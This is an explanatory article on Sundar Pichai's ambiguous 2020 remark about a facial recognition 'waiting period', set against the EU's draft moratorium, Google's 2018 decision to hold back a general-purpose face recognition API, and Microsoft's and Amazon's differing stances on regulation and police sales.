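# Sundar Pichai's 2020 support for a temporary moratorium on facial recognition

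## What did Pichai say in Brussels, and what ban was the EU considering?

On 20 January 2020 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, spoke about artificial intelligence at a think tank in Brussels and said of facial recognition that "maybe there's a waiting period". The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, was then preparing a policy paper on AI, and a leaked draft included a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places as one possibility. Such a ban, meant to give lawmakers time to work out rules or safeguards, is called a moratorium. The news agency Reuters reported that Pichai had backed the ban. It is unclear whether he did, because his remark was a single loosely worded sentence and several news outlets overstated how firm the draft was.

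### Facial recognition in public places

Facial recognition is software that compares a face in an image with stored faces. A typical system finds the face, turns it into a list of numbers describing its features, and measures how close that list is to the lists in its database. If two lists are close enough, the system reports a match.

Verification and identification both rely on this comparison. Verification confirms who someone is, as when a phone checks the face in front of it against its owner's. Identification finds out who someone is by checking an unknown face against a database. Google's *Our approach to facial recognition* gives an example of each: "face authentication", which lets only the right person reach sensitive information, and nonprofits' use of face recognition against the trafficking of minors.

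Cameras in public places caused the most worry because they can be used to identify people without their cooperation. People choose to unlock a phone with their face, but the operator of a station camera can check every passer-by against a watch list. Activists called this matching inaccurate and intrusive, according to Silicon UK's *EU Proposes Five-Year Ban On Facial Recognition Technology*, which also cited a December 2019 US government study that found the algorithms of the time significantly less accurate on African-American and Asian faces than on Caucasian ones. Such errors matter more in crowds. If, for example, a system wrongly matched one innocent face in a thousand to someone on the list, a station with 100,000 travellers a day would have about a hundred false alarms daily.

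Germany already wanted automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, and France was preparing a legal framework for adding it to video surveillance, according to Stolton's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, published by the news site EURACTIV. Regulators had begun to act against the technology under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Sweden's data protection authority, for instance, had fined a municipality €20,000 for using it to monitor school attendance.

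### The December draft

In a white paper, the Commission sets out policy options before proposing any law. Ursula von der Leyen became the Commission's president on 1 December 2019 and had promised a legislative approach to AI within her first hundred days, so officials were writing quickly. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran dates the draft to mid-December 2019. It leaked on 17 January 2020, three days before Pichai's appearance, according to *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, an assessment by Gasparotti and Harta (2020) for the German think tank Centre for European Policy. The draft's provisional title was "Structure for the White Paper on artificial intelligence – a European approach".

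In 18 pages the Commission's officials went through five regulatory options:

- a voluntary label for trustworthy AI
- requirements for public authorities, together with rules on facial recognition
- binding requirements for high-risk applications
- changes to safety and liability law
- a system of public oversight

The ban was part of the option on public authorities and facial recognition. According to the text Stolton quoted, the future rules might include a "time–limited ban" on facial recognition in public spaces. It would apply to private and public actors for a definite period, "e.g. 3–5 years", while experts developed a sound method for assessing the technology's effects and ways of managing its risks. Gasparotti and Harta add that the officials wanted to consider exceptions, including for research and development and for security.

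The exception for security could have been very wide. Police forces and border agencies were among the main prospective users of facial recognition in public places, and a generous exception would have left much of their use unrestricted. The draft also covered only public spaces, so it would not have affected face unlock on phones.

The Commission's officials did not recommend the ban. They called it "a far-reaching measure that might hamper the development and uptake of this technology", and preferred to apply the EU's existing data protection law. Drozdiak (2020) reported this for Bloomberg on the day of the leak, in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*. The three options that officials did recommend were requirements for high-risk applications, changes to safety and liability law, and an oversight system. Gasparotti and Harta shared the officials' doubts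 about a complete ban, and added that companies from outside the EU already dominated the market, so a halt would set back Europe's own developers in particular.

Later coverage left out much of this detail. Three to five years, given only as an example of how long a ban might last, became "up to five years" and then five years. Coverage also presented the ban as a proposal, although its drafters had argued against it. MediaPost's *Google Chief Calls For Suspension Of Facial Recognition Technology* described the EU as "reportedly preparing to impose" the ban. A month later, the Commission left the moratorium out of the final white paper, as Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* reported.

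### The speech and the conversation

Pichai made his general case in print before the speech. In *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI* (2020), a Financial Times article dated 19 January, he wrote that companies could not just build new technology and "let market forces decide how it will be used". He mentioned facial recognition briefly, listing its "nefarious uses" among the real concerns about AI. The article and the next day's speech share whole sentences.

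Bruegel, an economics think tank, hosted the event at the Square conference centre. The programme on the page for Bruegel's *Partnering with Europe on responsible AI* (2020) scheduled a twenty-minute keynote address, followed by a twenty-minute conversation between Pichai and Guntram Wolff, Bruegel's director.

In a cautious keynote, Pichai said that AI needed regulation and that the open question was how to go about it. He asked for "a proportionate approach, balancing potential harms with social opportunities", and for compatible American and European rules. Drozdiak (2020), in *‘A.I. needs to be regulated’*, reported his view that lawmakers need not "start from scratch" because they could build on the GDPR and existing rules for medical devices, though self-driving cars would need new law. Pichai said facial recognition could help find missing people but that others might use it for "nefarious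 reasons". The Associated Press, whose report PBS published as *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), worked from a transcript of the speech and noted that he offered no specific proposals.

Pichai seems to have mentioned the waiting period only in the conversation after his prepared remarks. Reuters' first story of the day, *Google owner calls for 'proportionate approach' to AI regulation* (Foo and Chalmers, 2020), drew on those remarks and doesn't mention a pause or a ban. Neither does the Associated Press report. Later versions of the Reuters story include the remark alongside other unscripted comments by Pichai.

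Bruegel released the conversation as a podcast, *AI in Europe* (Pichai and Wolff, 2020). In *AI in Europe*, a short note on his own website, Wolff listed its subjects as why and how to regulate AI, whether to worry about big companies like Google, and "many other things", so facial recognition can only have taken up a few minutes. The news reports that quote Pichai's answer leave out the question, which might show what he meant by "it", the first word of his key sentence.

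Pichai also planned to meet privately with two members of the Commission in Brussels that day. Frans Timmermans led its climate programme. Margrethe Vestager oversaw competition and digital policy, had charge of the plans for AI, and had fined Google more than €8 billion in antitrust cases. In *Industry giants make their voices heard*, an article for the Brussels news service Agence Europe, Petitjean wrote that Pichai called for "proportionate" regulation in a meeting with the two, and that he also supported the idea of a moratorium. If he expressed that support in the private meeting, it would be better evidence than anything he said at the public event. But Petitjean quotes no words about a moratorium, and the positions she attributes to him match those from the public event point for point, so she may have confused the two events.

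### "Maybe there's a waiting period"

The fullest English version of the remark is in the Reuters story that The Japan Times printed. It has three parts.

Pichai began by saying that it was important for governments to tackle facial recognition "sooner rather than later" and "give a framework for it". This is the best-attested part of his remarks. The German agency dpa, reporting separately from Reuters, wrote that he insisted facial recognition must be among the AI technologies that governments regulate first. W&V ran the dpa story as *Google-Chef fordert rasche Regeln für Gesichtserkennung* ("Google chief demands swift rules for facial recognition"). The French agency AFP, in The Jordan Times' *Google chief urges ‘proportionate’ AI regulation* (2020), reported that he called the technology one of the "higher-risk applications" that governments should look at as a priority, with China's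 use of it for public surveillance as the example.

Pichai's next remark made the headlines: "It can be immediate but maybe there's a waiting period before we really think ..." He finished by saying it was "up to governments to chart the course".

Small differences between the printed versions suggest that reporters were transcribing live speech in a hurry. The earlier Reuters text, published by ARY News as *Google CEO backs temporary ban on facial-recognition technology* (2020), has governments "charter" the course, and MediaPost has "dominant regulation" where the others have governments and regulations. These variants don't change the meaning, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on any one word.

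Pichai could have meant two things by waiting. He may have meant a pause in use, with companies and public bodies holding off from facial recognition until society has decided how they may use it. Or he may have meant that governments could either regulate the technology at once or wait a while to see how people use it.

The grammar gives some support to reading the "waiting period" as a delay before regulation. "It can be immediate" comes right after a sentence about governments giving a framework, so "it" most naturally means the framework. Khari Johnson of VentureBeat read it that way and put "facial recognition regulation" in square brackets after the word. If the rules can be immediate, "but maybe there's a waiting period" sounds like the alternative, in which the rules come later. "How it's being used" also describes use that is already happening.

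Pichai was probably suggesting a pause in the use of facial recognition rather than a delay in regulating it. A delay would have contradicted his call for action soon, made in the sentence before, whereas rules introduced immediately could themselves include a period in which nobody deploys the technology. The dpa reporter understood him this way, writing that a "Wartezeit", or waiting time, might be necessary as part of the swift rules he was asking for. Google's own conduct also supports this reading. Since 2018 the company had declined to sell a general-purpose facial recognition API, a cloud service that lets any customer's software identify faces, while it worked out safeguards. Pichai had just described this restraint in Brussels, so he probably had a similar pause in mind for governments. In dpa's account, he explained that Google had held back because it realised the technology was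 full of risks.

So Pichai probably meant a pause in use, though his sentence is too loose to be certain. Even a pause in use, as he describes it, falls well short of the Commission's option. In the words the agencies quote, he says "maybe", does not say how long the pause would last, does not limit it to public spaces, and does not use the word "ban" or "moratorium". He also does not mention the draft, although it had been in the news for three days and he may well have had it in mind.

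### From "maybe" to "backed"

Reuters changed its account during the day. Its first story led with the "proportionate approach". The next said Pichai "backed an EU proposal to temporarily ban facial-recognition technology" "because of the possibility" of nefarious uses. In the version published by The Japan Times, the proposal had "won backing" from him and a cool response from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who preferred narrower rules. The contrast between the two companies made a better story, but it depended on presenting Pichai as clearly on one side.

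In the second version, Reuters gives the "nefarious" uses as Pichai's reason for the waiting period, with the word "because." He listed those uses among AI's dangers in his prepared speech, before turning to Google's decision about its own products, and he mentioned the waiting period in his unscripted remarks. He may have connected the two himself on stage, but the quotations do not show him doing so.

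Other journalists used weaker wording. VentureBeat described him as "open to" a moratorium, which fits the quotation best, though a few lines later Johnson writes that he spoke in favour of the Commission's five-year version. ITPro's *Microsoft disagrees with EU facial-recognition ban* reports him as saying that a moratorium may be necessary. Biometric Update's *Google CEO backs facial biometrics moratorium and calls for AI regulation* follows Reuters in saying, in its headline and first sentence, that Pichai supports the moratorium, but later says only that the EU proposal "apparently" fits "at least somewhat" with his perspective. AFP left out the waiting period.

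Pichai's call for proportion could be read as an argument for or against a ban. He said that balancing harms against opportunities mattered most "in areas that are high risk and high value", and gave facial recognition as an example because it can help find missing people but can also be put to nefarious uses. A blanket ban would block the benefits along with the harms, but a short ban limited to public places, with exceptions, could still count as a proportionate response to a serious risk.

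Pichai's prepared speech leaned towards building on existing law, although the press presented him that day as endorsing a ban. In *Microsoft and Google just can't agree on proposed ban on facial recognition*, MacSurfer's copy of a ZDNet article, he argues that the EU can adapt laws such as the GDPR to manage the risks of AI and facial recognition. The Commission's officials had recommended a similar approach instead of a ban.

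Later that week, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Pichai again supported regulation of AI while emphasising that AI must be used to improve, according to Johnson in VentureBeat. Johnson paraphrases the remark rather than quoting it, and it concerned AI in general. Applied to facial recognition, it would be an argument against any pause, and Smith had made nearly the same argument against the ban in Brussels. But Pichai could consistently hold that most AI improves through use and that facial recognition is risky enough to justify waiting.

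### Praise and suspicion

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, accepted the Reuters account without question. Neema Singh Guliani, its senior legislative counsel, said that Pichai was "right to back a temporary ban on face recognition" and that the United States should also halt police use immediately. Her call was urgent because the New York Times had revealed that weekend that a small company, Clearview AI, had collected about three billion pictures from the internet and was selling police forces a tool to search them by face.

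Guliani was asking for much more than Pichai had offered. Pichai had urged the United States and the EU to coordinate their rules on AI, but none of his reported remarks in Brussels asked for an American halt to facial recognition or singled out the police. The Commission's option might not have given her what she wanted either, since police work is the obvious candidate for a security exception. She could still fairly conclude from his remarks that the head of one of the largest AI companies thought the technology risky enough to need early rules and perhaps a pause.

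Technology journalists were more suspicious. The Verge, in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says there is ‘no question’ …* (2020), pointed out that Pichai had not called for rivals such as Amazon to stop selling facial recognition, and asked why Google did not demand direct regulation of the technology if it thought it endangered the public. Pichai partly answered this complaint at Bruegel, where he asked governments to take up facial recognition specifically, and soon, though he did not ask them to stop anyone from selling it.

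TechCrunch, another technology news site, published a harsher piece that accused Pichai of wanting regulation without hard limits. Biometric Update called the piece "opinion-heavy" but said it reflected many observers' scepticism about advice on AI rules from a company that builds AI and has often been in trouble with regulators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) carried a similar jibe from a Washington Post newsletter, which said Silicon Valley's executives were embracing regulation "as long as the rules are written on their terms."

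TechCrunch's charge is largely fair as a description of the keynote. Pichai spoke of balance, alignment and sector-by-sector rules, and by the news agencies' accounts he named no use of AI that the law should forbid. The waiting period is the exception, because a pause in use would have been a hard limit while it lasted. It would also have cost Google less than the companies already selling facial recognition. But he raised it as a possibility and left the decision to governments, so a critic could reasonably say that he had not asked for a prohibition.

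## What had Google decided in 2018 about selling facial recognition?

Google had decided not to sell facial recognition as a general cloud service for the time being. Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, announced this on 13 December 2018, near the end of a post on Google's blog about a summit in Bangkok and the company's AI projects in Asia. He wrote that facial recognition had both good and bad uses, and that Google Cloud, unlike some other companies, had "chosen not to offer general-purpose facial recognition APIs" until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions".

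Reuters' *Alphabet CEO backs temporary ban on facial-recognition, Microsoft disagrees* (2020) said that Google had stated the policy "last month", which would mean December 2019. Walker's post was thirteen months old by then, and there is no sign that Google repeated the policy in December 2019. Google did publish a page on its approach to facial recognition at some point in 2019, but wrote there only that it had been "so cautious" about offering the technology to others. Most likely a reporter saw a December date and got the year wrong. Because the Commission's officials were writing their draft in December 2019, the error could easily lead a reader to conclude that Google had adopted the policy in response to the European debate. The policy was still in force, since Pichai repeated it in Brussels, as Fortune (2020) reported.

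### Selling a face-matching service

An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software use another's. With a facial recognition API, a customer typically uploads pictures of the people it wants to recognise. Its software then sends in new images, perhaps from a camera, and the provider's computers return the likely matches. Microsoft's service could search a customer's private collection of up to a million people, according to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud won’t sell facial recognition tech yet, ‘working through’ policy questions*. Google Cloud sold face detection software, which could find the faces in a picture but not identify whose they were.

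The service is general-purpose because the customer chooses whose faces to look for and why. An office could upload photos of its staff to open doors for them, and a police force could upload photos of people who had attended a protest. The provider runs the same software for both. It does not need to know who the people are, and it does not see what happens to them after a match.

A provider can forbid some uses in its contract, but it will struggle to find out whether customers comply. Google had this problem even with a much narrower service for recognising celebrities. It paid the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to examine that service, and BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) pointed to Google's "limited insight" into what customers did with it. A company that sells a general-purpose API therefore gives up most of its control over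 how customers use it.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google's employees argued for much of 2018 about whom the company should build AI for. In March the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel the work, and about a dozen resigned, according to Fortune (2018). Google then said it would not renew the contract.

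On 7 June 2018 Pichai published Google's AI Principles, a list of seven objectives and four kinds of technology that the company would not build or deploy. One of the four was technology that gathers or uses information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". The word "vague" in the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) fits this clause, because Google did not name the norms and left room for any surveillance that does not break them. European governments were planning to use facial recognition at stations and airports, so the clause could not settle whether Google might sell it to a police force. Pichai also promised to keep working with governments and the military in areas other than weapons, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

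The principles contain no rule about facial recognition. They do list factors for judging whether people might misuse a technology, including whether Google is supplying a general-purpose tool or building something for a particular customer. Project Maven was work for a particular customer, and employees objected to Google's direct part in it. If Google had sold a general-purpose API, it would have been less involved in each use but would also have known less about how customers were using it.

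A few days after Walker's post, *Google AI Principles updates, six months in* described how Google applied the principles. Staff had carried out more than 100 reviews of products and deals, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. Most projects passed, but Google had "decided to hold off on" a few, and gave the general-purpose facial recognition API as its example.

Google said in its *Response to Request for Information* (2022), written for the White House, that it had commissioned BSR in 2018 to assess the effects of facial recognition on human rights. It then decided against the general-purpose API and advised its product teams to work on narrow uses instead. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), customers in several industries had been asking for the technology, and in 2018 the company decided to offer it in "certain well-defined situations".

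The decision had two parts, but Walker announced only what Google would hold back, not its plan to sell facial recognition in narrower forms. Google had never made the technology generally available, so it was not withdrawing anything, and Biometric Update was wrong in 2019 to describe the announcement as a "suspension" of Google's facial recognition offering. Google did give up possible sales. In its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), it took credit for holding back "despite potential business opportunities", but gave no figure for them.

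### What Walker left open

Walker's commitment covered one kind of product from one division, Google Cloud. He set no end date and did not name the questions Google had to answer before selling. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted in its summary of Bloomberg's report that Walker also did not say whether Google would refuse police or military customers if it did start selling. Google could therefore decide for itself when it had answered its questions, and then start selling without breaking the commitment.

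The ACLU described Google's commitment in firmer terms than Walker had. In a statement that day (ACLU, 2018), it said Google would not sell "a facial recognition surveillance product" until the technology's dangers were addressed. Walker had written about questions, which are easier to settle. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU's California branch called the announcement "a strong first step".

On 15 January 2019, nearly 90 organisations, including the ACLU, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked Google to go further. In an open letter to Pichai and Walker (ACLU, 2019), they called on the company to "fully commit" to never releasing a facial recognition product that governments could use. They argued that the technology gives governments an unprecedented power to track where people go and whom they meet, that authorities would use it most heavily against immigrants, religious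 minorities and people of colour, and that people would come to fear being watched at protests. They wrote that the dangers "can only be fully addressed by stopping its use by governments".

Walker's wording implied that more work might make the product safe to sell. If the main danger is the power facial recognition gives the state, technical work will not remove it, and a more accurate system could make the tracking worse. Google does not seem to have accepted the coalition's demand, which was very broad because a government can buy almost anything on open sale. A year later, Pichai was still describing a decision about general-purpose APIs, with no separate promise about governments.

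In spring 2019, Google set up a council of eight outside advisers to consider the hardest problems raised by its principles, such as facial recognition. It abandoned the council just over a week later, according to Biometric Update's *Google cancels AI ethics council plans following controversy*, after more than 2,300 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

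### Restraint before 2018

Google had been holding back facial recognition for years before Walker's post. In 2011 Hartmut Neven, who led its work on image recognition, described an app that would identify people who had agreed to take part. He said in CNN's *Google making app that would identify peoples faces* that Google would release face recognition "once we have acceptable privacy models in place", much the same condition Walker set seven years later.

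Eric Schmidt, who had just moved from chief executive to executive chairman, was more definite that May, telling a Google conference in Britain that the company was "unlikely" to build a facial recognition database, according to IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011). He called the technology's accuracy "very concerning", probably meaning that it worked too well, and worried that a popular product might lead governments to pass sweeping laws with unintended consequences. He favored restraint partly to avoid regulation, whereas Pichai was asking for regulation in 2020.

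Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quotes Schmidt telling another conference on 31 May 2011 that "we actually built that technology and we withheld it". As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. Space Daily reported that he feared someone might combine it with surveillance databases and use it for oppression. The Star Tribune covered a talk at the University of Minnesota in which he described a system that photographed a room and identified the people in it. The system had a 50 per cent chance of naming someone from a front-on picture if at least 13 photographs of that person were on the internet. By this account, Google had built and shelved something close to the tool that Clearview AI was selling to police forces in January 2020.

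The closest precedent for the 2018 decision was Google's policy on Glass, its camera-equipped spectacles. In May 2013, while US lawmakers were pressing it about privacy, Google told developers that it would not approve facial recognition apps for Glass "at this time", as Chapman (2013) reported for AFP. As with the cloud API, the worry was what outsiders would build with Google's technology, and Google again set no end date. The following month, Google (2013) told privacy regulators in a letter that it had said for several years it would not put facial recognition in its own products "without having strong privacy protections in place". That condition allowed it to add the technology wherever it judged the protections strong enough.

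### Face matching in Google's own products

By January 2020 Google had used that freedom several times. Google Photos groups pictures that seem to show the same person. Google calls this clustering, not identification, because it doesn't require knowing who the person is. But once a user names a group, the software in effect finds a known person in that user's library. In early 2019 Google was arguing in court that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not cover the service, Biometric Update reported.

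Google's Nest security cameras come closer to surveillance. A paid feature called Familiar Faces lets owners teach the camera to recognize certain faces, name them, and get an alert when one appears. The owner decides whether to turn the feature on, and visitors have no say.

In May 2019, five months after Walker's post, Google announced the Nest Hub Max, a household screen with a camera. Its Face Match feature recognises members of the household and shows each their own calendar and messages. According to Google's case study *Nest Hub Max*, Face Match is off by default and, after setup, matches faces entirely on the device without sending images to Google. In *Google Seeks to Establish Facial Recognition in Homes* (2019), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected to an "always on" device in the home and claimed that Google added people's use of it to their advertising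 profiles. Matching faces on the device does not address the advertising complaint, which is about what people do with the screen after it has recognised them. Google's Pixel 4 phone followed in October, with a face unlock that worked even when the owner's eyes were closed, as Biometric Update noted.

None of these products broke Walker's commitment, because Google designed each for a particular purpose and no customer could turn Face Match into a police watch list.

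Celebrity Recognition was a harder test because it was Google Cloud's own facial recognition API. *Google’s Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019) dates its launch to 30 October 2019. It finds well-known actors and athletes in films, programmes and sports coverage so that media companies can search their archives. 9to5Google's *Google Cloud unveils facial ‘Celebrity Recognition’ API that follows AI Principles* listed the conditions at launch. Google vetted each customer by hand and accepted only established media and entertainment companies. Customers could analyse only professionally produced video, and celebrities could ask Google to be removed.

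Google also kept control of the list of faces, and customers could not add anyone to it. This is probably the strongest safeguard, because it does not depend on the customer's honesty. A broadcaster that broke its contract and ran street footage through the service could still identify only celebrities. BSR, which had recommended several of the other restrictions, thought that together they gave Google "a firm basis to reduce risks". But it also warned that customers Google refused might go to a less careful provider. Google paid for the assessment, though BSR kept editorial control.

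### What a ban in public spaces would have touched

The temporary ban in the Commission's draft would have had little effect on these products. Face Match works inside the home, while Google Photos and Celebrity Recognition analyse stored pictures and video. Some of that material shows streets or stadiums, but the matching happens later and elsewhere, so the ban would have covered it only if lawmakers had extended it to any image taken in public.

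Nest cameras were the most exposed to a moratorium. A camera above a front door may also film the pavement, and with Familiar Faces switched on it could compare passers-by with the owner's list. Whether that counted as facial recognition in a public space would have depended on how lawmakers defined the term and whether they exempted households. Even if it did, Google could have switched off Familiar Faces in Europe and kept selling the cameras.

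Google did not sell a general-purpose facial recognition API, the product best suited to matching faces in stations, shops and stadiums. The ban would therefore have cost it mainly sales it had already chosen to put off.

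## How did Google's position compare with Microsoft's and Amazon's?

Microsoft and Amazon both sold the kind of product Google was holding back, and Amazon's customers included police forces. Microsoft asked for laws to govern facial recognition and described them in far more detail than Google did, but it opposed a moratorium, first in its home state of Washington and then in Brussels.

Observers had grouped the three companies differently after Walker's announcement in December 2018. Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges* placed Google closer to Microsoft than to Amazon. In a USA Today article republished by the ACLU of New Hampshire, the ACLU contrasted Google with both rivals because only Google was refusing to sell facial recognition. The following month, its coalition wrote to all three companies, asking them not to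 sell the technology to governments.

### Microsoft's call for laws

In June 2018 critics noticed an old marketing post in which Microsoft discussed its contract with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and said the agency might use facial recognition. The government was then separating migrant children from their parents at the southern border. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, responded in July with *Facial recognition technology* (2018). He wrote that the contract covered email, calendars and documents, not facial recognition. He also asked Congress to regulate the technology, starting with a bipartisan expert commission.

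Smith argued that a company changes little by withdrawing, because governments can buy from its competitors. He also thought that elected governments should regulate companies, rather than unelected companies regulating governments. These are reasons not to rely permanently on restraint like Google's, but they don't rule out restraint while legislators work. Microsoft was itself turning down some customers.

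By December he had dropped the idea of waiting for a commission. In Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, published alongside a speech in Washington, D.C., he asked governments to start passing laws in 2019. He wanted them to require that:

- sellers explain the limits of their software and let independent testers check it for accuracy and bias
- people review the software's results before making decisions with serious consequences
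- businesses put up clear notices, with customers consenting by walking in
- police get a court order before using facial recognition to track a particular person in public, except in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury

The consent rule was weak, since a shopper who objected could only shop elsewhere. Smith acknowledged that consumer groups would want more and that European law already required more.

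That month Microsoft also published six principles for its own work: fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. In three of them, Microsoft promised only to "strive" or "encourage". In the other three, it made firmer commitments to document what the technology could and could not do, forbid customers to use it for unlawful discrimination, and not deploy it for police surveillance that the company believed put democratic freedoms at risk. As with Google's unanswered questions, the company itself would judge whether it had met the test.

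Smith's best-known example of a refused sale involved a police force in California. In NPR's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Discusses The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2019 interview, he said the force wanted the software in all its cars to check every driver it stopped against a database of suspects, and would take anyone who matched to the station for questioning. He said Microsoft refused because the technology was not ready and innocent people would end up "in the back of police cars". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* adds that he expected the errors to affect mostly women and minorities, because developers had trained the software largely on pictures of white men. Smith did not name the force, so the story rests on his word.

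Microsoft did supply facial recognition to a prison. Smith defended the sale by saying that the software had relatively few people to tell apart, which made mistakes less likely, and that it helped keep prisoners safe. His reasons in both cases were largely about accuracy, so a better product might have made the California sale acceptable. But he told Reuters, in an interview carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition for mass surveillance "anywhere in the world".

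### The Washington moratorium

Legislators in Washington State considered two competing bills in early 2019. One, drafted by the ACLU, would have barred state and local agencies from using facial recognition until they met certain conditions. These included a report from the state attorney general showing that the software was equally accurate across skin colours, genders and ages, according to Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*. Microsoft preferred the other, a general privacy bill with rules much like Smith's. GeekWire quoted him as being "quite bullish" that the bill could become a model for the rest of the world.

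Microsoft lobbied against the moratorium, Biometric Update reported, citing Wired. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019) is milder, listing Microsoft's witness, Natasha Crampton, under "Other" rather than "Opposed". But the testimony summarised under "Other" was in substance opposition, as it included the complaint that the bill blocked many good uses, such as reuniting missing children with their families and speeding up passport control. Smith had also declined to support a moratorium on police use that January, when the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini asked him about it at Davos.

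The complaint was stronger against the Washington State bill than it would have been against the European Commission's draft. The bill covered every government use of facial recognition, even checks for driving licence fraud, whereas the draft was limited to public spaces.

The House committee replaced the moratorium with narrower rules. Agencies could use facial recognition if they followed the state's existing law on biometric data, but they could not monitor public spaces without probable cause or run the software on police body camera footage. The ACLU's state branch objected to Microsoft's preferred bill, arguing that notices would not reduce surveillance and that police would use the emergency exception as a loophole. Washington passed a facial recognition law in 2020. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Microsoft called it a "significant breakthrough" and that the ACLU's branch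 promised to keep pushing for a moratorium.

### Smith's case against the European ban

Smith criticised the European ban in Brussels on the same day that Pichai spoke there, but almost certainly at a different event. Some reports put him at Pichai's event, but Bruegel's programme lists only Pichai and Wolff. According to Microsoft (2020), Smith was at the company's Brussels centre on 20 January, discussing his book *Tools and Weapons* with the podcaster Azeem Azhar. When asked there about limiting facial recognition, he said that the only way to improve technology was to use it, which closely matches the words Reuters quoted. The Verge cited an earlier interview, and he may well have made the same points twice. The two executives were not debating each other, although some headlines implied that they were.

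He made three arguments, all quoted in The Japan Times. The first was about missing children. He said he was "really reluctant" to stop people from using technology that could reunite families. Microsoft had written in 2018 that police in New Delhi identified almost 3,000 missing children in four days during a trial. But a charity can compare a photograph of a child in a shelter with pictures supplied by parents without putting a camera in a public place, and the Commission's option would not have stopped that.

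The ban would have affected a case Smith had described in July 2018, in which a camera recognises a missing girl as someone walks her down the street. To find her, the system must also check everyone else on the street. Commission officials were considering a security exception, which might have allowed the police, but probably not a charity, to run such a search.

Smith also argued that lawmakers should not ban a technology if they could deal with the problem "with a scalpel instead of a meat cleaver". The Commission's officials largely agreed, since they preferred to apply existing data protection law. ZDNet noted that, apart from the ban, his views on regulation were not very different from theirs.

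Some of the rules Smith wanted, such as compulsory independent testing, still had to be written, and a moratorium would have covered the time that took. He had warned in December 2018 that facial recognition could spread within five years in ways much harder to reverse, which is a good reason to pause its use in public while legislators work. Smith instead wanted legislators to pass a few simple rules quickly and add more later, but this would avoid the need for a pause only if they did act quickly.

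Smith's last argument was that the only way to make technology better "is to use it". Khari Johnson replied in VentureBeat that developers can also improve it in laboratories or limited settings. Smith had partly answered this in a 2018 speech, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018), where he said that software that works well in a laboratory may do worse in the field, with different data. For example, a station has bad light and moving crowds, which stored photographs may not reproduce.

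The research exception the Commission's officials had in mind could have met much of this need, for example by letting developers test their systems on volunteers in a real station. Smith himself had been unwilling to let the California police improve the software by trying it on drivers. More accurate software would also do nothing to prevent mass surveillance, and Smith told Azhar that the technology must not be used for mass surveillance that conflicts with fundamental rights.

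### Amazon and Rekognition

Amazon's facial recognition service is called Rekognition. Microsoft noted in its July 2018 post that a group of Amazon employees had objected to the company's work for ICE and repeated the ACLU's concerns about police use of the technology.

The ACLU tested Rekognition that year on members of Congress. Supporters of the Washington moratorium told legislators that facial recognition had falsely identified 28 of the 535 members as criminals in a test, or about one in twenty. The result shows that the software could make serious mistakes about well-photographed people. It doesn't give an error rate for police work in general, because the number of false matches depends on the size of the database and how close a resemblance the operator accepts as a match.

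Amazon and Microsoft also differed over independent testing. Smith complained in December 2018 that some companies responded to advocacy groups' tests with immediate "rejections and criticism". He named nobody, but Amazon, which had disputed the ACLU's method, fits the description. He wanted the law to require every provider to open its service to testers. Such a law would have suited Microsoft, whose algorithms had just ranked at or near the top of the 127 tested in a US government evaluation.

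Amazon asked for a change to such a requirement in Washington's privacy bill, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Advocates For Washington State AI Regulation Bill* (2019). Reuven Carlyle, the state senator who sponsored the bill, said that Amazon had "a deep skepticism and concern about meaningful restrictions on facial recognition", but in Biometric Update's later account he described the company's requests as minor adjustments. By then Amazon had also proposed its own guidelines for responsible use. It was willing to discuss rules but showed less enthusiasm for them than Microsoft did, and it kept selling to the police.

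### June 2020

Five months after the Brussels speeches, Microsoft and Amazon both announced that they would not supply facial recognition to American police for the time being. The announcements followed protests over the death of George Floyd, a Black man whom a white police officer had pinned to the ground in Minneapolis. IBM was first, saying it would stop selling facial recognition for the foreseeable future. Amazon then barred police from using its technology for one year. On 11 June, Smith said Microsoft would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

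Amazon's pause would end on a fixed date whether or not Congress had acted, while Microsoft's could last indefinitely. Microsoft also gave up less, because Brad Smith, its president, said it had no US police departments as customers. According to FedScoop's *Microsoft president won’t commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*, Smith did not commit to pausing sales to federal agencies. He said only that none of them used the technology at the time and that Microsoft would not let it be used in ways that led to bias.

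Like Google, Microsoft was now withholding a product until someone had dealt with its risks. Microsoft was waiting for Congress to pass a law, which anyone could verify, while only Google could say when it had answered its own questions. Smith remained uneasy about withdrawing because, he said, if all the responsible companies left the market, they would leave it to those "not prepared to take a stance".

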